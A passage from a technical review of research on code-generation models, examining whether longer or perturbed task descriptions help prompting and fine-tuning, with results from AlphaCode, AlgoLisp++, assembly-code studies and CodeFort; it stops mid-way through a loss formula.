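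Findings about prompts don't transfer directly to training. A better prompt helps with one task without changing the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning on better descriptions has to improve the model's performance on later prompts, which may be short and vague. A description that makes a task very easy could be a poor training example, since the model would learn little from it about filling in missing details.

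### Fine-tuning on longer descriptions

In *DataRecipe*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied which properties of a dataset matter in fine-tuning. They trained seven open models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. None of their experiments varied the length of the descriptions, but the length differs between datasets. The table gives HumanEval pass@1 for two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, an open code model.

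| Training data | Descriptions | Code | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 33.5 | 47.6 |
| MBPP | One line | Whole functions | 40.2 | 53.7 |
| CoNaLa | One line | Single lines | 18.3 | 34.2 |
| ODEX | One line | Short snippets | 36.0 | 47.6 |
| CodeAlpaca | Varied | Varied | 28.7 | 47.6 |
| DS-1000 | Detailed scenarios | Fairly simple solutions | 41.5 | 51.8 |

The length of the descriptions does not predict these scores. MBPP and DS-1000 were the two most helpful datasets, although MBPP has the briefest kind of description and DS-1000 the most detailed. CoNaLa's descriptions are as short as ODEX's, yet only CoNaLa lowered the scores seriously. Its code is a likelier cause, since HumanEval requires whole functions and CoNaLa trains a model to write single lines.

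Kim and colleagues concluded that MBPP worked best for models under 2 billion parameters and DS-1000 for the larger ones. This is at most weak evidence that larger models get more out of detailed descriptions. On HumanEval, the two DeepSeek models show the reverse, and Llama 2, a general model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 12.8% to 2.4% after training on DS-1000. The datasets also differ in subject, size and the kind of code they contain. The study's size statistics aren't much help in isolating the effect of description length. MBPP scores 8.7 out of 10 for number of characters despite its one-line descriptions, so that measure seems to reflect mostly code. The researchers also capped training examples at 512 tokens, too few to fit many contest problems with their solutions.

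Two of the study's experiments compared a rewritten dataset with the original. In one, GPT-3.5 corrected mismatches between descriptions and code in MBPP. The effects on the seven models were mixed and not statistically significant (p = 0.129). In the other, GPT-4 converted CodeAlpaca's 2,190 examples to a uniform format modelled on whole functions with signatures and annotations. Every model improved on every benchmark (p = 0.000061). This result, the study's strongest, concerns format. GPT-4 rewrote the code as well as the descriptions and may have corrected errors, so the gain provides little evidence about wording and none about length.

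*Ada-Instruct* (2023), which describes a method for generating training instructions with a fine-tuned model, offers a more direct comparison. The researchers randomly sampled two sets of 5,000 instructions, one restricted to lengths under 90 and one with no limit. A model fine-tuned on the short set solved 95 HumanEval problems (57.9%), and one fine-tuned on the unrestricted set solved 100 (61.0%). This gap could easily be due to chance.

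The two sets also contained different tasks. A task that takes more words to state is probably more complex, and the researchers say their method produces instructions that are both longer and closer to the target problems. They appear to have computed the training loss on both the instructions and the programs. If so, longer instructions also gave the model more text to learn from.

*WizardCoder* (2023) popularised another way of producing longer tasks. Its authors had a language model repeatedly rewrite the tasks in Code Alpaca to make them more complex, then fine-tuned code models on the results. The rewriting rules raise the difficulty towards that of sites like LeetCode, set limits on running time and memory, or insert erroneous code as a distraction. The authors took the last idea from attacks on code models, but they didn't search for inputs on which their own model failed. An extra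 requirement usually lengthens a description, but it also changes which program is correct. A model trained on the rewritten tasks therefore learns from harder programs as well as longer text, so its scores can't be used to measure the effect of length alone.

The closest test of length alone comes from mathematics. *How Do Humans Write Code?* (2024) trained models to solve maths problems by writing programs. Most of the questions had 20 to 30 tokens, and the new training template extended the instructions to 80. To test whether the extra length explained the results, the study replaced the added text with a mixture of commas, exclamation marks and full stops. It mixed the characters because a model can learn to predict a single repeated one and reach a low training loss without learning anything useful. The filler did not help. This rules out a benefit from longer input as such, at least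 in that setting, but punctuation is a poor substitute for a wordy description in English.

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a code model on short and long descriptions that give the same information about the same tasks.

### Summarising long problems

There is more evidence on prompting, and at first it seems to favour short descriptions. In *Less is More*, Kuznia, Mishra and colleagues (2022) gave Codex summaries of long programming problems instead of the originals. The problems came from DeepMind's contest collection and from APPS, a set gathered from programming websites. Crowdworkers wrote two summaries of each problem. The basic one removed repetition and replaced invented situations with direct instructions, and the expert one kept only what an experienced programmer would need. The researchers also used PEGASUS, a text-summarising model, to condense the same APPS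 problems. The scores are the percentage of problems for which the program passed every test.

| Description given to Codex | APPS | Contest collection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.5 | 12.5 |
| Basic human summary | 34.8 | 23.8 |
| Expert human summary | 35.6 | 25.0 |
| PEGASUS summary | 16.9 | Not tested |

Human summaries doubled the number of contest problems that Codex solved, from 10 to 20 out of 80. The gain on APPS was 4 to 5 points. Kuznia and colleagues advertise a gain of about 8 points, but that figure compares the better of two summaries of each problem with a single original. On the hardest APPS problems, where the model still has to find a difficult algorithm however clear the statement is, summaries raised the score only from 4.8% to 5.7%, about one problem.

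Brevity does not seem to explain these gains, since the PEGASUS summaries nearly halved the score on APPS. Summaries by GPT-3 did less harm but still scored slightly below the originals, with 18.9% against 20.2% on a different selection of APPS problems and 10.0% against 12.5% on the contest problems. Kuznia and colleagues examined the summaries that did worst and concluded that the model had lost important information. When they excluded problems on which a summary had made results worse, the machine summaries roughly matched the originals. However, the unadjusted scores are more reliable, because that adjustment selects problems by their outcome.

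The human summaries may have helped by removing distractions. Kuznia and colleagues describe stray words misleading Codex, for example causing it to build a list because the word "list" appeared in a problem about graphs. Perturbation studies find the same kind of reliance on superficial cues, and a long story contains more words that could mislead the model.

### What simplifying a problem can give away

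In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode team also simplified the wording of five problems. They generated 100,000 programs for each version, using a 1-billion-parameter model they had trained on contest problems. The share of correct programs rose for all five, in one case from 1% to 85%.

In one of the five problems, a schoolgirl named Mocha has a list of numbers. She can repeatedly choose a stretch of the list and combine each number in it with the number at the mirrored position by bitwise AND, which keeps a binary 1 only where both numbers have one. The task is to make the largest number in the list as small as possible. A solver has to notice that combining all the numbers with one another gives the best result. The simplified version just asks for the bitwise AND of the whole list, and the share of correct programs rose from 12% to 56%.

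The new description is far shorter, but it includes the insight that was hard to find in the original problem. Someone who has understood a problem can easily include such an insight when summarizing it, and some of the crowdworkers may have done so. When that happens, the gain comes from the added help, even though the text is shorter.

Another of the team's tests separates length from information better. They started from an already simplified problem, which asks for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list, and generated 50,000 programs for each of several rewordings. The original wording produced 17.1% correct programs, and a verbose version with irrelevant explanation did no worse, at 19.4%. When the description asked for the largest "function" of two neighbouring numbers, without specifying a product, the rate fell to 0.03%. This was only one problem, and the team suggest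 that the model may have done better with the verbose wording because its training problems were verbose.

The team also removed whole parts of contest descriptions. Here the score is the percentage of problems solved when the system can submit ten programs chosen from 1,024:

| What the model received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full description | 13.8 |
| Without the input and output examples | 10.4 |
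| Without the story and task | 6.9 |
| Without the input and output specification | 4.8 |

Removing the specification hurt performance most, presumably because the model then had to guess how to read the input. Rearranging the three parts made little difference. In a related test, deleting each word with a probability of 40% roughly halved the score, from 13.5% to 6.7%. These deletions were random, whereas someone writing a good summary chooses which words to leave out.

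### Adding detail to short prompts

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, approached the question from the other end and measured how scores change as a description grows. Their method, PartialOrderEval, starts with a very detailed description of each problem, which GPT-4.1 writes with the reference solution in view but without reproducing it in full. A smaller model then condenses this text to limits between 10 and 200 words. The function's name and inputs stay the same throughout. The researchers applied the method to HumanEval and to 120 scientific problems in C++ from a benchmark named ParEval, half of which require parallel code that splits its work among several processor cores. These are the pass@1 scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open code model:

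| Description | HumanEval | ParEval, parallel code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 48.3 |
| 200-word summary | 92.1 | 80.0 |
| Full detail | 86.0 | 96.7 |
| Original benchmark wording | 86.6 | 66.7 |

On HumanEval, short summaries gave most of the benefit. A 50-word summary brought the score to 79.9% and a 100-word summary to 86.0%, about the same as the original wording. The full description solved about ten fewer problems than the 200-word summary. On parallel programming tasks, however, the score kept rising up to the most detailed description. When a model can already solve a task, the description only has to identify it, whereas on harder tasks the extra steps in a longer description help. The model scored 48.3% with no description at all, probably because function names such as `prefixSum` practically state the task.

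The scores at full detail should be read with some caution because a description written from the solution can reveal the algorithm, much like the simplified problem about Mocha. Zi and colleagues also edited or regenerated the detailed descriptions of 25 ParEval problems so that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B would reach at least 80% on every problem. That model's nearly perfect score on ParEval is therefore partly a result of how the descriptions were prepared.

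One comparison in the study shows that gaps in a task description hurt performance. When Zi and colleagues kept a random 80% of the paragraphs in the detailed HumanEval descriptions, the same model scored 74.7%, less than with the 50-word summaries. The summaries were presumably much shorter, but they covered the whole task. The researchers conclude that length alone doesn't reliably predict performance.

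The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 label what each summary contained. Nearly all summaries stated the goal, even with a 10-word limit. Input and output formats, unusual cases and step-by-step breakdowns became much more common as the limit rose, so they are plausible reasons for the gains. The researchers did not add or remove these elements one at a time, so the relative value of each is unknown.

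In real projects, a prompt may also contain code that the new function has to work with. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *BioCoder*, tested this on functions from bioinformatics software. One kind of prompt contained only a summary of the function and its first line. A longer kind added all the surrounding context, such as imports, classes and other functions. For a third kind, the researchers selected only the context that the function needed, partly by hand. The scores are pass@1:

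| Prompt | GPT-3.5, Python | GPT-4, Python | GPT-3.5, Java | GPT-4, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 24.7 | 13.2 | 17.4 | 19.5 |
| Summary and all context | 22.8 | 10.7 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Summary and necessary context | 28.8 | 38.4 | 43.5 | 45.0 |

Adding the full context produced worse results than adding none, while adding only the necessary context produced better results, in most cases by a wide margin. Formatting may explain some of this. The paper's sample small prompt includes instructions to return valid code and indent the function's body, which its sample full prompt lacks. Across the prompts in one tally of GPT-4's errors, programs with invalid syntax fell from 1,342 to 388 out of 4,140 when the necessary context replaced the full context. But programs that crashed while running also fell, from 2,321 to 996, as one would expect if the model could now identify which classes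 and functions were available.

Smaller models mostly did best with the summary alone. Some of them could accept only 2,048 tokens, and the average Python prompt had 2,791, so part of the text may have been cut off. That does not explain the result for StarCoder, a code model that accepts 8,192 tokens. Its Python score fell from 4.7% with the summary to 0.1% with the necessary context added, which suggests that it could not use the extra information.

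### The same facts in 38 words and 664

Most of these prompting experiments changed the information along with the length. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, held the information fixed. They asked models to write code that returned five configuration values found only in a description, such as a `max_retries` setting of 5. The code was so easy to write that success depended almost entirely on finding the values.

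In the first test, descriptions with one, three or five of the facts led to one, three or five correct values, respectively. The second test compared a 38-word description with a 664-word one that contained the same five facts. Three models, the smallest with 4 billion parameters, failed all eight attempts without a description and succeeded in all eight with either the short or the long version.

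Next they made the task harder. The description now covered 28 settings, many with easily confused names such as `max_retry_delay` and `connection_max_retries`, and the test checked ten of them. Attempts with the short description again got perfect scores, but every attempt with the long one failed. This looked like strong evidence that long descriptions do harm.

The explanation turned out to be simpler. The short version listed the exact names of the settings. The long version described each setting in words and never gave its name. A model could understand perfectly well that the text was about the number of times to retry a connection and still not know whether the program should use `connection_max_retries` or some other name. Arman and Molybog rewrote the long version to include the exact names, still scattered among paragraphs of filler:

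| Description | Gemini Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, names listed | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Long, names missing | 0 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Long, names included | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |

The apparent effect of length disappeared. But the test can't rule out a small effect, because every complete description led to a perfect score, so no version could do better than another. The researchers also set the models to choose the most probable token each time, so the number of attempts overstates the amount of independent evidence. And looking up values is much easier than working out an algorithm from a long story.

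*Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested the effect of extra text on harder problems. It gave two recent reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, 1,055 competitive programming tasks with and without a long added input. With the added input, accuracy fell from 87% to 85% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 89% to 88% for gpt-oss-120b, and the models wrote about 24% and 33% less reasoning, respectively. Extra text therefore still affects recent models, but it lowers their accuracy only slightly on problems of this kind.

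Arman and Molybog also tested descriptions on real software projects, where the model had to fix a reported problem in an existing file. When they hid the file, a detailed description of it raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When the model could see the file, such descriptions did not help. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 9 of 15 problems in one project with no description, 8 with a description of about 80 words and only 4 with the full-length one. The researchers attribute the loss to redundancy. Given a complete description of a file it could already see, the model sometimes rewrote the whole file when a small correction would have been enough. Fifteen problems is a small sample, however, and in a larger test of the short descriptions, 33 of 58 problems were fixed without one and 29 with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

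### What this implies for training

These results are compatible if a description helps by adding information that the model needs and can use. A careful summary keeps that information and may even add an insight, so Codex did better with less text, but a careless summary loses needed information. A detailed description of a parallel program supplies steps that the model lacked, while a description of a file the model can already see adds nothing. The summary shortens the text and the detailed description lengthens it, yet both can help. Padding itself hurts performance, probably more for Codex in 2022 than for the models of 2026.

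For fine-tuning, this suggests choosing descriptions by how well they determine the program. If a description omits a necessary fact, the model can lower its loss only by guessing, and it can often guess well from a descriptive function name or a half-remembered solution. Incomplete descriptions could therefore teach the model to rely on these cues, which makes it brittle. With a complete description, the model can succeed by following the text. Contest problems can give it practice at this, because it has to find the requirements within a story, but so can short, complete descriptions. None of the training studies has tested this idea directly.

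Longer descriptions could still help indirectly when training includes perturbations. They have more room to repeat information, so a model has more chances to recover a deleted keyword from the rest of the prompt. If this is why the contest problems helped Bloom only when combined with perturbations, padding a dataset with irrelevant sentences should not help, but stating important requirements twice in different words might.

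A model trained only on thorough descriptions may also do poorly on short, vague ones. AlphaCode did better with a verbose wording, which hints that a model does best on the style of text it was trained on, and people who use programming assistants often write a single vague sentence. A model fine-tuned on long descriptions therefore needs testing on short ones as well.

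## Rewritten training descriptions in two specialised languages

Two early studies altered the wording of training descriptions without making them longer, so they tested adversarial training alone. One used a small language designed for research, and the other used assembly, a low-level language whose instructions closely match the processor's. In both, the training helped most when the altered test descriptions resembled the altered training ones.

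### A dataset built from templates

*Neural Program Search* (Polosukhin and Skidanov, 2018) introduced AlgoLisp, a set of about 100,000 short programming problems. Each problem has an English description, ten tests and a reference program in a language based on Lisp, in which code is written as nested brackets. For example, the program for "Given a string a, what is the length of a" is `(strlen a)`.

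Polosukhin and Skidanov started with several dozen homework tasks. They made parts of each task replaceable, so that "even" could become "prime" or "positive", and then combined the tasks at random. A task about finding even numbers and one about sorting could become a problem that asks for the even numbers in sorted order. The training and test sets share no programs, but their descriptions come from the same templates and use a vocabulary of only 230 words. About a tenth of the problems have reference programs that fail their own tests, so later researchers usually exclude those problems from testing.

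*Learning to Infer Program Sketches* (Nye, Hewitt and colleagues, 2019) introduced SketchAdapt, a system that solved 95.8% of the remaining test problems. A neural network with about 7 million parameters reads the description and writes a program, leaving holes where the code is hard to predict. A search then tries different ways to fill the holes until the program gives the right outputs on a few examples. With the full training set, the network solved 95.6% of the problems without the search, while the search solved only 8.0% without the network's partial programs. SketchAdapt's high score therefore depended almost entirely on how well a small network interpreted template-generated English.

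### Five ways to alter a description

Anand, Kayal and Singh (2021), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Synthetic Code Generation*, tested how much of this performance survives a change of wording. They altered about 1,000 test descriptions, divided equally among five classes of perturbation:

| Class | Example | Does the correct program change? |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy removal | "all the numbers" becomes "the numbers" | No |
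| Synonym replacement | "what is" becomes "what equals" | No |
| Voice conversion | "Given a number a, your task is…" becomes "Your task is…, given a number a" | No |
| Variable change | "a string a" becomes "a string b" | Yes |
| Variable interchange | Every *b* becomes *c* and every *c* becomes *b* | Yes |

The name "voice conversion" is misleading. Anand and colleagues describe it as changing the active voice to the passive, but their example stays in the active voice and only moves the opening clause to the end. In their example of variable interchange, the original description asks for the part of a list that starts at position *b*, but the reference program starts at position *d*.

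Two students rated ten altered descriptions from each class, along with the originals, for grammar and naturalness. The altered ones scored slightly lower on average, with 3.7 out of 5 for grammar compared with 4.1 for the originals. The students did not judge whether the altered descriptions still specified the right program.

The researchers also tested two models of their own based on the Transformer, the architecture used in modern language models. One was a standard Transformer, and the other had an extra gate meant to filter out irrelevant parts of the description. Both did slightly better than SketchAdapt on the original descriptions, solving 96.8% and 96.3%.

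### How the researchers altered the training data

To make the models more robust, Anand and colleagues created a larger training set, AlgoLisp++. For each training description, their algorithm may add altered copies in three ways:

1. With a probability of 50%, it makes a copy with random word edits. It deletes, inserts or substitutes up to a tenth of the words. For insertions and substitutions, BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, supplies the new words.
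2. With a probability of 20%, it makes a copy by back-translation. Google Translate turns the description into German and then back into English, which usually rephrases it.
3. With a probability of 10%, it replaces the word that receives the most attention in the Transformer's first layer with a random word.

The word edits and the attention-based replacement do not change certain important words, such as "sum", "maximum" and "prime". Each altered description keeps its original program, and the original descriptions stay in the training set. The algorithm never checks whether an alteration makes a model fail, so this is training on perturbed data.

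AlgoLisp++ has 142,644 training examples, compared with 79,214 in AlgoLisp. The paper's text says that the algorithm added 89,214, but the difference between the totals is 63,430. The lower figure also fits the algorithm's probabilities, which would add about 80% of the original number if it considers every description for each kind of change. In that case, about five-eighths of the new examples have random word edits, a quarter come from back-translation and an eighth have attention-based replacements.

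The average description length barely changed, from 38.17 to 37.97, apparently in words, although Anand and colleagues call the units characters. A stable average is expected because the algorithm favours deletion for descriptions of above-average length and the other two edits for shorter ones. The paper also gives 37.97 as the average for the whole original dataset, so the exact figure may be a copying error, but longer descriptions still can't explain the results.

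Some edits obscured the task. One original description asks whether a list "reads the same from both ends". BERT replaced "same" with "integers", so the model has to learn to write a palindrome checker from a description that no longer clearly asks for one. It can still succeed by associating "from both ends" with palindromes. Training on such examples may make the model more tolerant of bad wording, but it also rewards relying on a superficial cue.

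### One class accounts for most of the gain

The table shows the percentage of problems each model got wrong, first after training on AlgoLisp and then after training on AlgoLisp++. The averages cover the five classes of perturbation but not the original descriptions.

| Test descriptions | SketchAdapt | Transformer | Gated Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 → 5.6 | 3.2 → 5.7 | 3.7 → 5.3 |
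| Redundancy removal | 4.7 → 3.7 | 3.7 → 3.2 | 3.2 → 4.2 |
| Synonym replacement | 5.7 → 4.4 | 8.1 → 4.7 | 8.1 → 8.2 |
| Voice conversion | 70.2 → 19.6 | 24.9 → 24.4 | 24.4 → 23.6 |
| Variable change | 48.0 → 41.5 | 42.5 → 36.0 | 42.5 → 34.4 |
| Variable interchange | 70.0 → 67.9 | 67.7 → 62.5 | 67.2 → 67.7 |
| Average | 39.7 → 27.4 | 29.4 → 26.2 | 29.1 → 27.6 |

SketchAdapt's average error fell by 12.3 points, but 82% of that drop came from voice conversion. Across the other four classes, the average error fell only from 32.1% to 29.4%. The two Transformers, which started with much lower error on voice conversion, improved by 3.2 and 1.5 points on average.

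Back-translation probably explains SketchAdapt's improvement on voice conversion. In the paper's example of back-translation, the original description begins "Given arrays of numbers a and b", and translation into German and back moves that phrase to the end. The example of voice conversion has the same change, so AlgoLisp++ may have contained thousands of descriptions with the word order that had confused SketchAdapt. If so, voice conversion was not really a held-out perturbation. However, Anand and colleagues did not test the three kinds of alteration separately, so they can't confirm which one was responsible.

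The standard Transformer's error rate on voice conversion barely fell with the same training data, from 24.9% to 24.4%, and the reason is less clear. The model already handled three-quarters of these descriptions, so it had less to learn about word order. But SketchAdapt reached a lower error rate, 19.6%, which suggests that the Transformer could have improved further. Back-translation is not a dependable remedy in other settings either. *GenCode* (2024), which trained models to analyse existing code, found that back-translation and random insertion contributed little to robustness.

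The researchers learned little about the remedy from removing redundant words and substituting synonyms. SketchAdapt's error rates on these classes, 4.7% and 5.7%, were already close to its 4.2% on the original descriptions, so the remedy had little room to lower them. Each class has about 200 descriptions, so a change of one percentage point represents only about two descriptions.

The altered training data also made all three models slightly worse on the original descriptions. SketchAdapt's accuracy fell from 0.958 to 0.944, and the standard Transformer's from 0.968 to 0.943. The Transformer's 2.5-point loss is nearly as large as its average gain of 3.2 points on altered descriptions. A user who mostly writes descriptions like those in the original dataset would get better results from a model trained without the extra data.

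The researchers also did not control for the amount of training. AlgoLisp++ has 80% more examples than AlgoLisp, and they did not train a model on the same number of unaltered examples. Extra training is unlikely to have cut SketchAdapt's error on voice conversion by 50 points, but it could explain some of the smaller gains.

### Why random word edits don't teach variable binding

To handle interchanged variables, a model has to connect each name with the role the description gives it, which researchers call variable binding. Training on AlgoLisp does little to teach this, because the dataset uses few variable names and usually introduces them in alphabetical order. Anand and colleagues suggest that these regularities contribute to the poor results.

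Suppose that many training descriptions introduce a list *a* and two numbers *b* and *c*, then ask for the part of the list from position *b* to position *c*. The correct program is always `(slice a b c)`. A model can get it right by learning that *b* comes before *c*, without checking which number the description calls the starting position. If the description then swaps the two names, the correct program is `(slice a c b)`, but the model still writes `(slice a b c)`. SketchAdapt made this kind of mistake when the researchers swapped two variables, writing the same code as before.

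Random word edits leave this shortcut intact. If an edit deletes "the" or changes "numbers" to "integers", the correct program is still `(slice a b c)`, so the shortcut still works and training does not discourage it. Edits to variable names could even reinforce it, because the program would stay the same and the model would learn to ignore the names in the description. The researchers do not say whether their algorithm protected variable names.

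SketchAdapt's search cannot reliably correct these mistakes. It checks finished programs against examples, but it changes only the parts that the network left as holes. If the network confidently writes the wrong variable instead of leaving a hole, the search will not change it.

An effective training example would swap the names in both the description and the program, so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. This answer-changing perturbation should be easy to automate in AlgoLisp because the variables are single letters. CodeFort later applied the idea to Python by renaming variables consistently in its training data.

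Transformers can learn variable binding when the training data requires it. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained one on short programs in which variables could get their values from other variables. The model had to follow chains of up to four such assignments and ignore irrelevant ones. It first guessed at random, then learned a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and only later developed a systematic way of tracking the variables. The shortcut presumably failed often enough for the model to gain from learning something better, a pressure that AlgoLisp++ did not add.

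Errors on the variable-change class fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, even though the algorithm did not deliberately rename variables. AlgoLisp++ expanded the training vocabulary from 292 words to 3,152, which may have reduced these errors by making the models better at handling unfamiliar words. The extra training may also have helped. The models still got more than a third of these problems wrong.

### Substituting and omitting words in assembly descriptions

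*Reading between the Lines* (Improta, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) follows up a 2023 experiment in which the same group trained models to write security-related assembly code from English descriptions. The 2023 dataset had 5,900 pairs of descriptions and code, most of them very short. The average pair had nine words of English and about six tokens of code.

The experiment used two kinds of answer-preserving perturbation, at least in intention:

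- **Word substitution** replaces about 10% of the words, and at least one, with words of similar meaning. The replacement has to be the same part of speech, so "store" can become "save" but not "stock". A list of protected words keeps programming terms unchanged.
- **Word omission** removes every word in one category. The category can be verbs, words for parts of a program such as "function" or "register", or specific names. This deletes about 13 or 14% of the words on average.

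The researchers used a language model to compare the meaning of each altered description with the original, and kept only those with a similarity above 0.80. They also asked 31 people with relevant expertise to rate a sample. About 85% of the descriptions that passed the filter scored at least 3 out of 5 for accuracy. This standard is not very demanding, since a 3 meant only "some confidence" that the description still matched the code.

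Omitting a word can easily make a task impossible. For example, the description "copy 0x4 into the BL register" names BL, one of several small storage locations in the processor, as the destination. Anyone who knows assembly could still follow the description without the word "register", but without "BL" they couldn't tell where to put the value. An earlier instruction might have made the destination obvious, but the models saw only one description at a time.

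### Gains with the same amount of training data

The group compared three models that differed in how much training they had before fine-tuning. Seq2Seq, an older type of network, had none. CodeBERT's encoder, which reads the description, was pretrained, but its decoder, which writes the code, was not. Both parts of CodeT5+, which has 220 million parameters, were pretrained on code and English.

For each kind of perturbation, the researchers altered 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the training descriptions. The altered descriptions replaced the originals, so the amount of training data stayed the same. The models fine-tuned only on original descriptions therefore serve as the control that the AlgoLisp study lacked.

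Three people checked whether each generated program did what the description asked. The table gives the percentage that were correct. The altered training descriptions always had the same kind of perturbation as the test descriptions.

| Test descriptions | Training descriptions altered | Seq2Seq | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 65 | 69 | 69 |
| Words substituted | 0% | 51 | 49 | 42 |
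| Words substituted | 25% | 52 | 62 | 63 |
| Words substituted | 50% | 57 | 66 | 62 |
| Words substituted | 100% | 57 | 64 | 67 |
| Words omitted | 0% | 33 | 32 | 37 |
| Words omitted | 25% | 38 | 45 | 46 |
| Words omitted | 50% | 39 | 46 | 47 |
| Words omitted | 100% | 40 | 48 | 47 |

Training on altered descriptions recovered most of the points that the pretrained models had lost to word substitution. CodeT5+ recovered 25 of the 27 points it had lost and CodeBERT recovered 17 of 20, but Seq2Seq recovered only 6 of 14. Most of the gain for the pretrained models came from altering a quarter of the training descriptions.

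In one case, a model that had learned to write code subtracting one register from another wrote the wrong operation when "subtract" became "deducting" in the description. After training on altered descriptions, it wrote the subtraction correctly. Pretraining had probably given CodeBERT and CodeT5+ some association between such words, but fine-tuning on a narrow set of descriptions had not trained them to use it. Seq2Seq had to learn the association from a few thousand short examples. This would explain why pretraining did not protect CodeT5+ from word substitutions at first but helped it benefit from the altered data.

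Training helped less with omitted words. All three models recovered less than half of their losses, with CodeT5+ regaining only 10 of the 32 points it had lost. Some of those losses may be impossible to recover through training, because a model can only guess at a missing name. The small difference between altering 25% and 100% of the training descriptions is consistent with such a limit.

These gains are much larger than those Mouselinos and colleagues found after perturbing prompts for small Python models. But the assembly models were tested on descriptions from the same dataset as their training data, while the Python models were trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval. The same procedure also altered the assembly models' training and test descriptions, so a model could see the same synonym in both. The researchers report no results for a model trained on substitutions and tested on omissions,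 or the reverse.

### Effects on the original descriptions

The 2023 experiment also tested whether altered training data helps with ordinary descriptions. The researchers altered half of the training descriptions and left the test descriptions unchanged. CodeT5+ was the only model that gained from both kinds of alteration, improving by 3.1 points with substitutions and 4.0 points with omissions. CodeBERT gained from neither. Seq2Seq improved by 4.6 points with substitutions, but omissions lowered its accuracy by up to about 2 points.

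The researchers attribute CodeT5+'s advantage to its more extensive pretraining, which may have helped it generalise from varied descriptions. This is plausible for omissions, because a model with extensive pretraining on code is more likely to recover the meaning of a shortened description. Without that pretraining, the omission just makes the training example less informative. Only CodeBERT's encoder was pretrained, so its decoder had to learn to write code from the fine-tuning data alone.

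Pretraining explains the results for substitutions less well, since Seq2Seq had none and gained the most. Vocabulary is a likelier explanation, because without pretraining a model's vocabulary comes only from its training data. Altering half of the descriptions with synonyms increased the number of different words from 2,536 to 2,939, and some of the new words may have appeared in the original test descriptions.

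Training on descriptions with words removed can help even when the test description is complete. In one example, the task was to move the bits of a value to the right, which requires the shift instruction `shr`. A model trained on the original data wrote `mov`, which copies a value, probably because "move" nearly always meant `mov` in its training data. After training on descriptions with missing words, it wrote `shr`. Seeing descriptions without the verb may have taught the model to rely less on it and more on words such as "right".

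The differences on original descriptions are small and should be interpreted cautiously. The test set had 590 descriptions, so a gain of 3.1 points is about 18 more correct programs. The researchers divided the data into training and test sets only once because people had to check every output. A different division could have changed the ranking of the models.

### Restoring the missing information

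In their later paper, Improta and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic perturbations may not reflect how people really write descriptions. They also note that the earlier method gave models no way to recover missing details from nearby instructions. For example, "Increment it" is ambiguous alone but clear after an instruction to move a value into a particular register.

They therefore fine-tuned models on inputs that included one or two preceding descriptions. With one relevant preceding description, the share of CodeT5+'s programs that exactly matched the reference rose from 59.4% to 62.4%, and CodeBERT's rose from 46.0% to 61.1%. A second preceding description gave CodeT5+ almost no further benefit and removed most of CodeBERT's gain.

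These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the added context. The models with one relevant preceding description had 1,047 training examples, against 770 for the models without any, and were tested on different tasks. A small version of CodeGen scored 30.9% without a preceding description, 43.7% with a relevant one, and 61.8% in a test where most of the preceding descriptions were irrelevant. Irrelevant text could not have supplied the missing details, so at least some of the improvement to 61.8% must have another cause, such as the larger training set of 1,293 examples or easier test problems.

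## Training with paired clean and perturbed code: CodeFort

In the AlgoLisp, assembly and small Python experiments, the models took the altered description as input and learned to generate only the program. Many code models instead learn from whole source files and predict every token, including function names and docstrings. If researchers add typos to those files, the model learns to write typos as well as to cope with them.

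*CodeFort*, published in 2024 by researchers at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, presents a way to train on perturbed source files without this side effect. The method raised the robust pass rate of a 6-billion-parameter model by 9 points over clean fine-tuning. Most of the gain came from one kind of perturbation, dead code, which the researchers had also put into the training data.

### What perturbed files teach a model to write

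For a file with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the ordinary training loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. Dead code is code that has no effect, such as a statement under the line `if False:`. If training files contain dead code, the model can lower its loss by giving `if False:` a higher probability, so it may start adding dead code to the programs it writes.

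Answer-changing perturbations, by contrast, produce code that the model should imitate. If a perturbation renames a variable in a half-finished function, the model has to learn to use the new name when completing the function.

CodeFort therefore trains the model to generate the tokens that answer-changing perturbations introduce, but uses only as input those that answer-preserving perturbations introduce.

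### Marking the tokens

To make a training pair, CodeFort applies up to two randomly chosen ReCode perturbations to a piece of code. It keeps the original next to the altered copy and records what happened to each token. The paper illustrates this with letters in place of tokens, starting from the sequence `A C D E F G H C I`. Two answer-preserving changes insert B after A and replace G H with Y. Two answer-changing ones replace every C with X and I with Z Z. The result is `A B X D E F Y X Z Z`, which has ten tokens instead of nine. In the table, the numbers in brackets are positions, counted from zero.

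| Original | Perturbed | Type of change | Does the model learn to write it? | Does CodeFort pair the predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | A (0) | None | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | B (1) | Answer-preserving | No | No |
| C (1) | X (2) | Answer-changing | Yes | No |
| D E F (2–4) | D E F (3–5) | None | Yes | Yes |
| G H (5–6) | Y (6) | Answer-preserving | No | No |
| C (7) | X (7) | Answer-changing | Yes | No |
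| I (8) | Z Z (8–9) | Answer-changing | Yes | No |

The loss on the perturbed copy leaves out B and Y. If *M* is the set of positions that answer-preserving perturbations changed, here 1 and 6, the masked loss is

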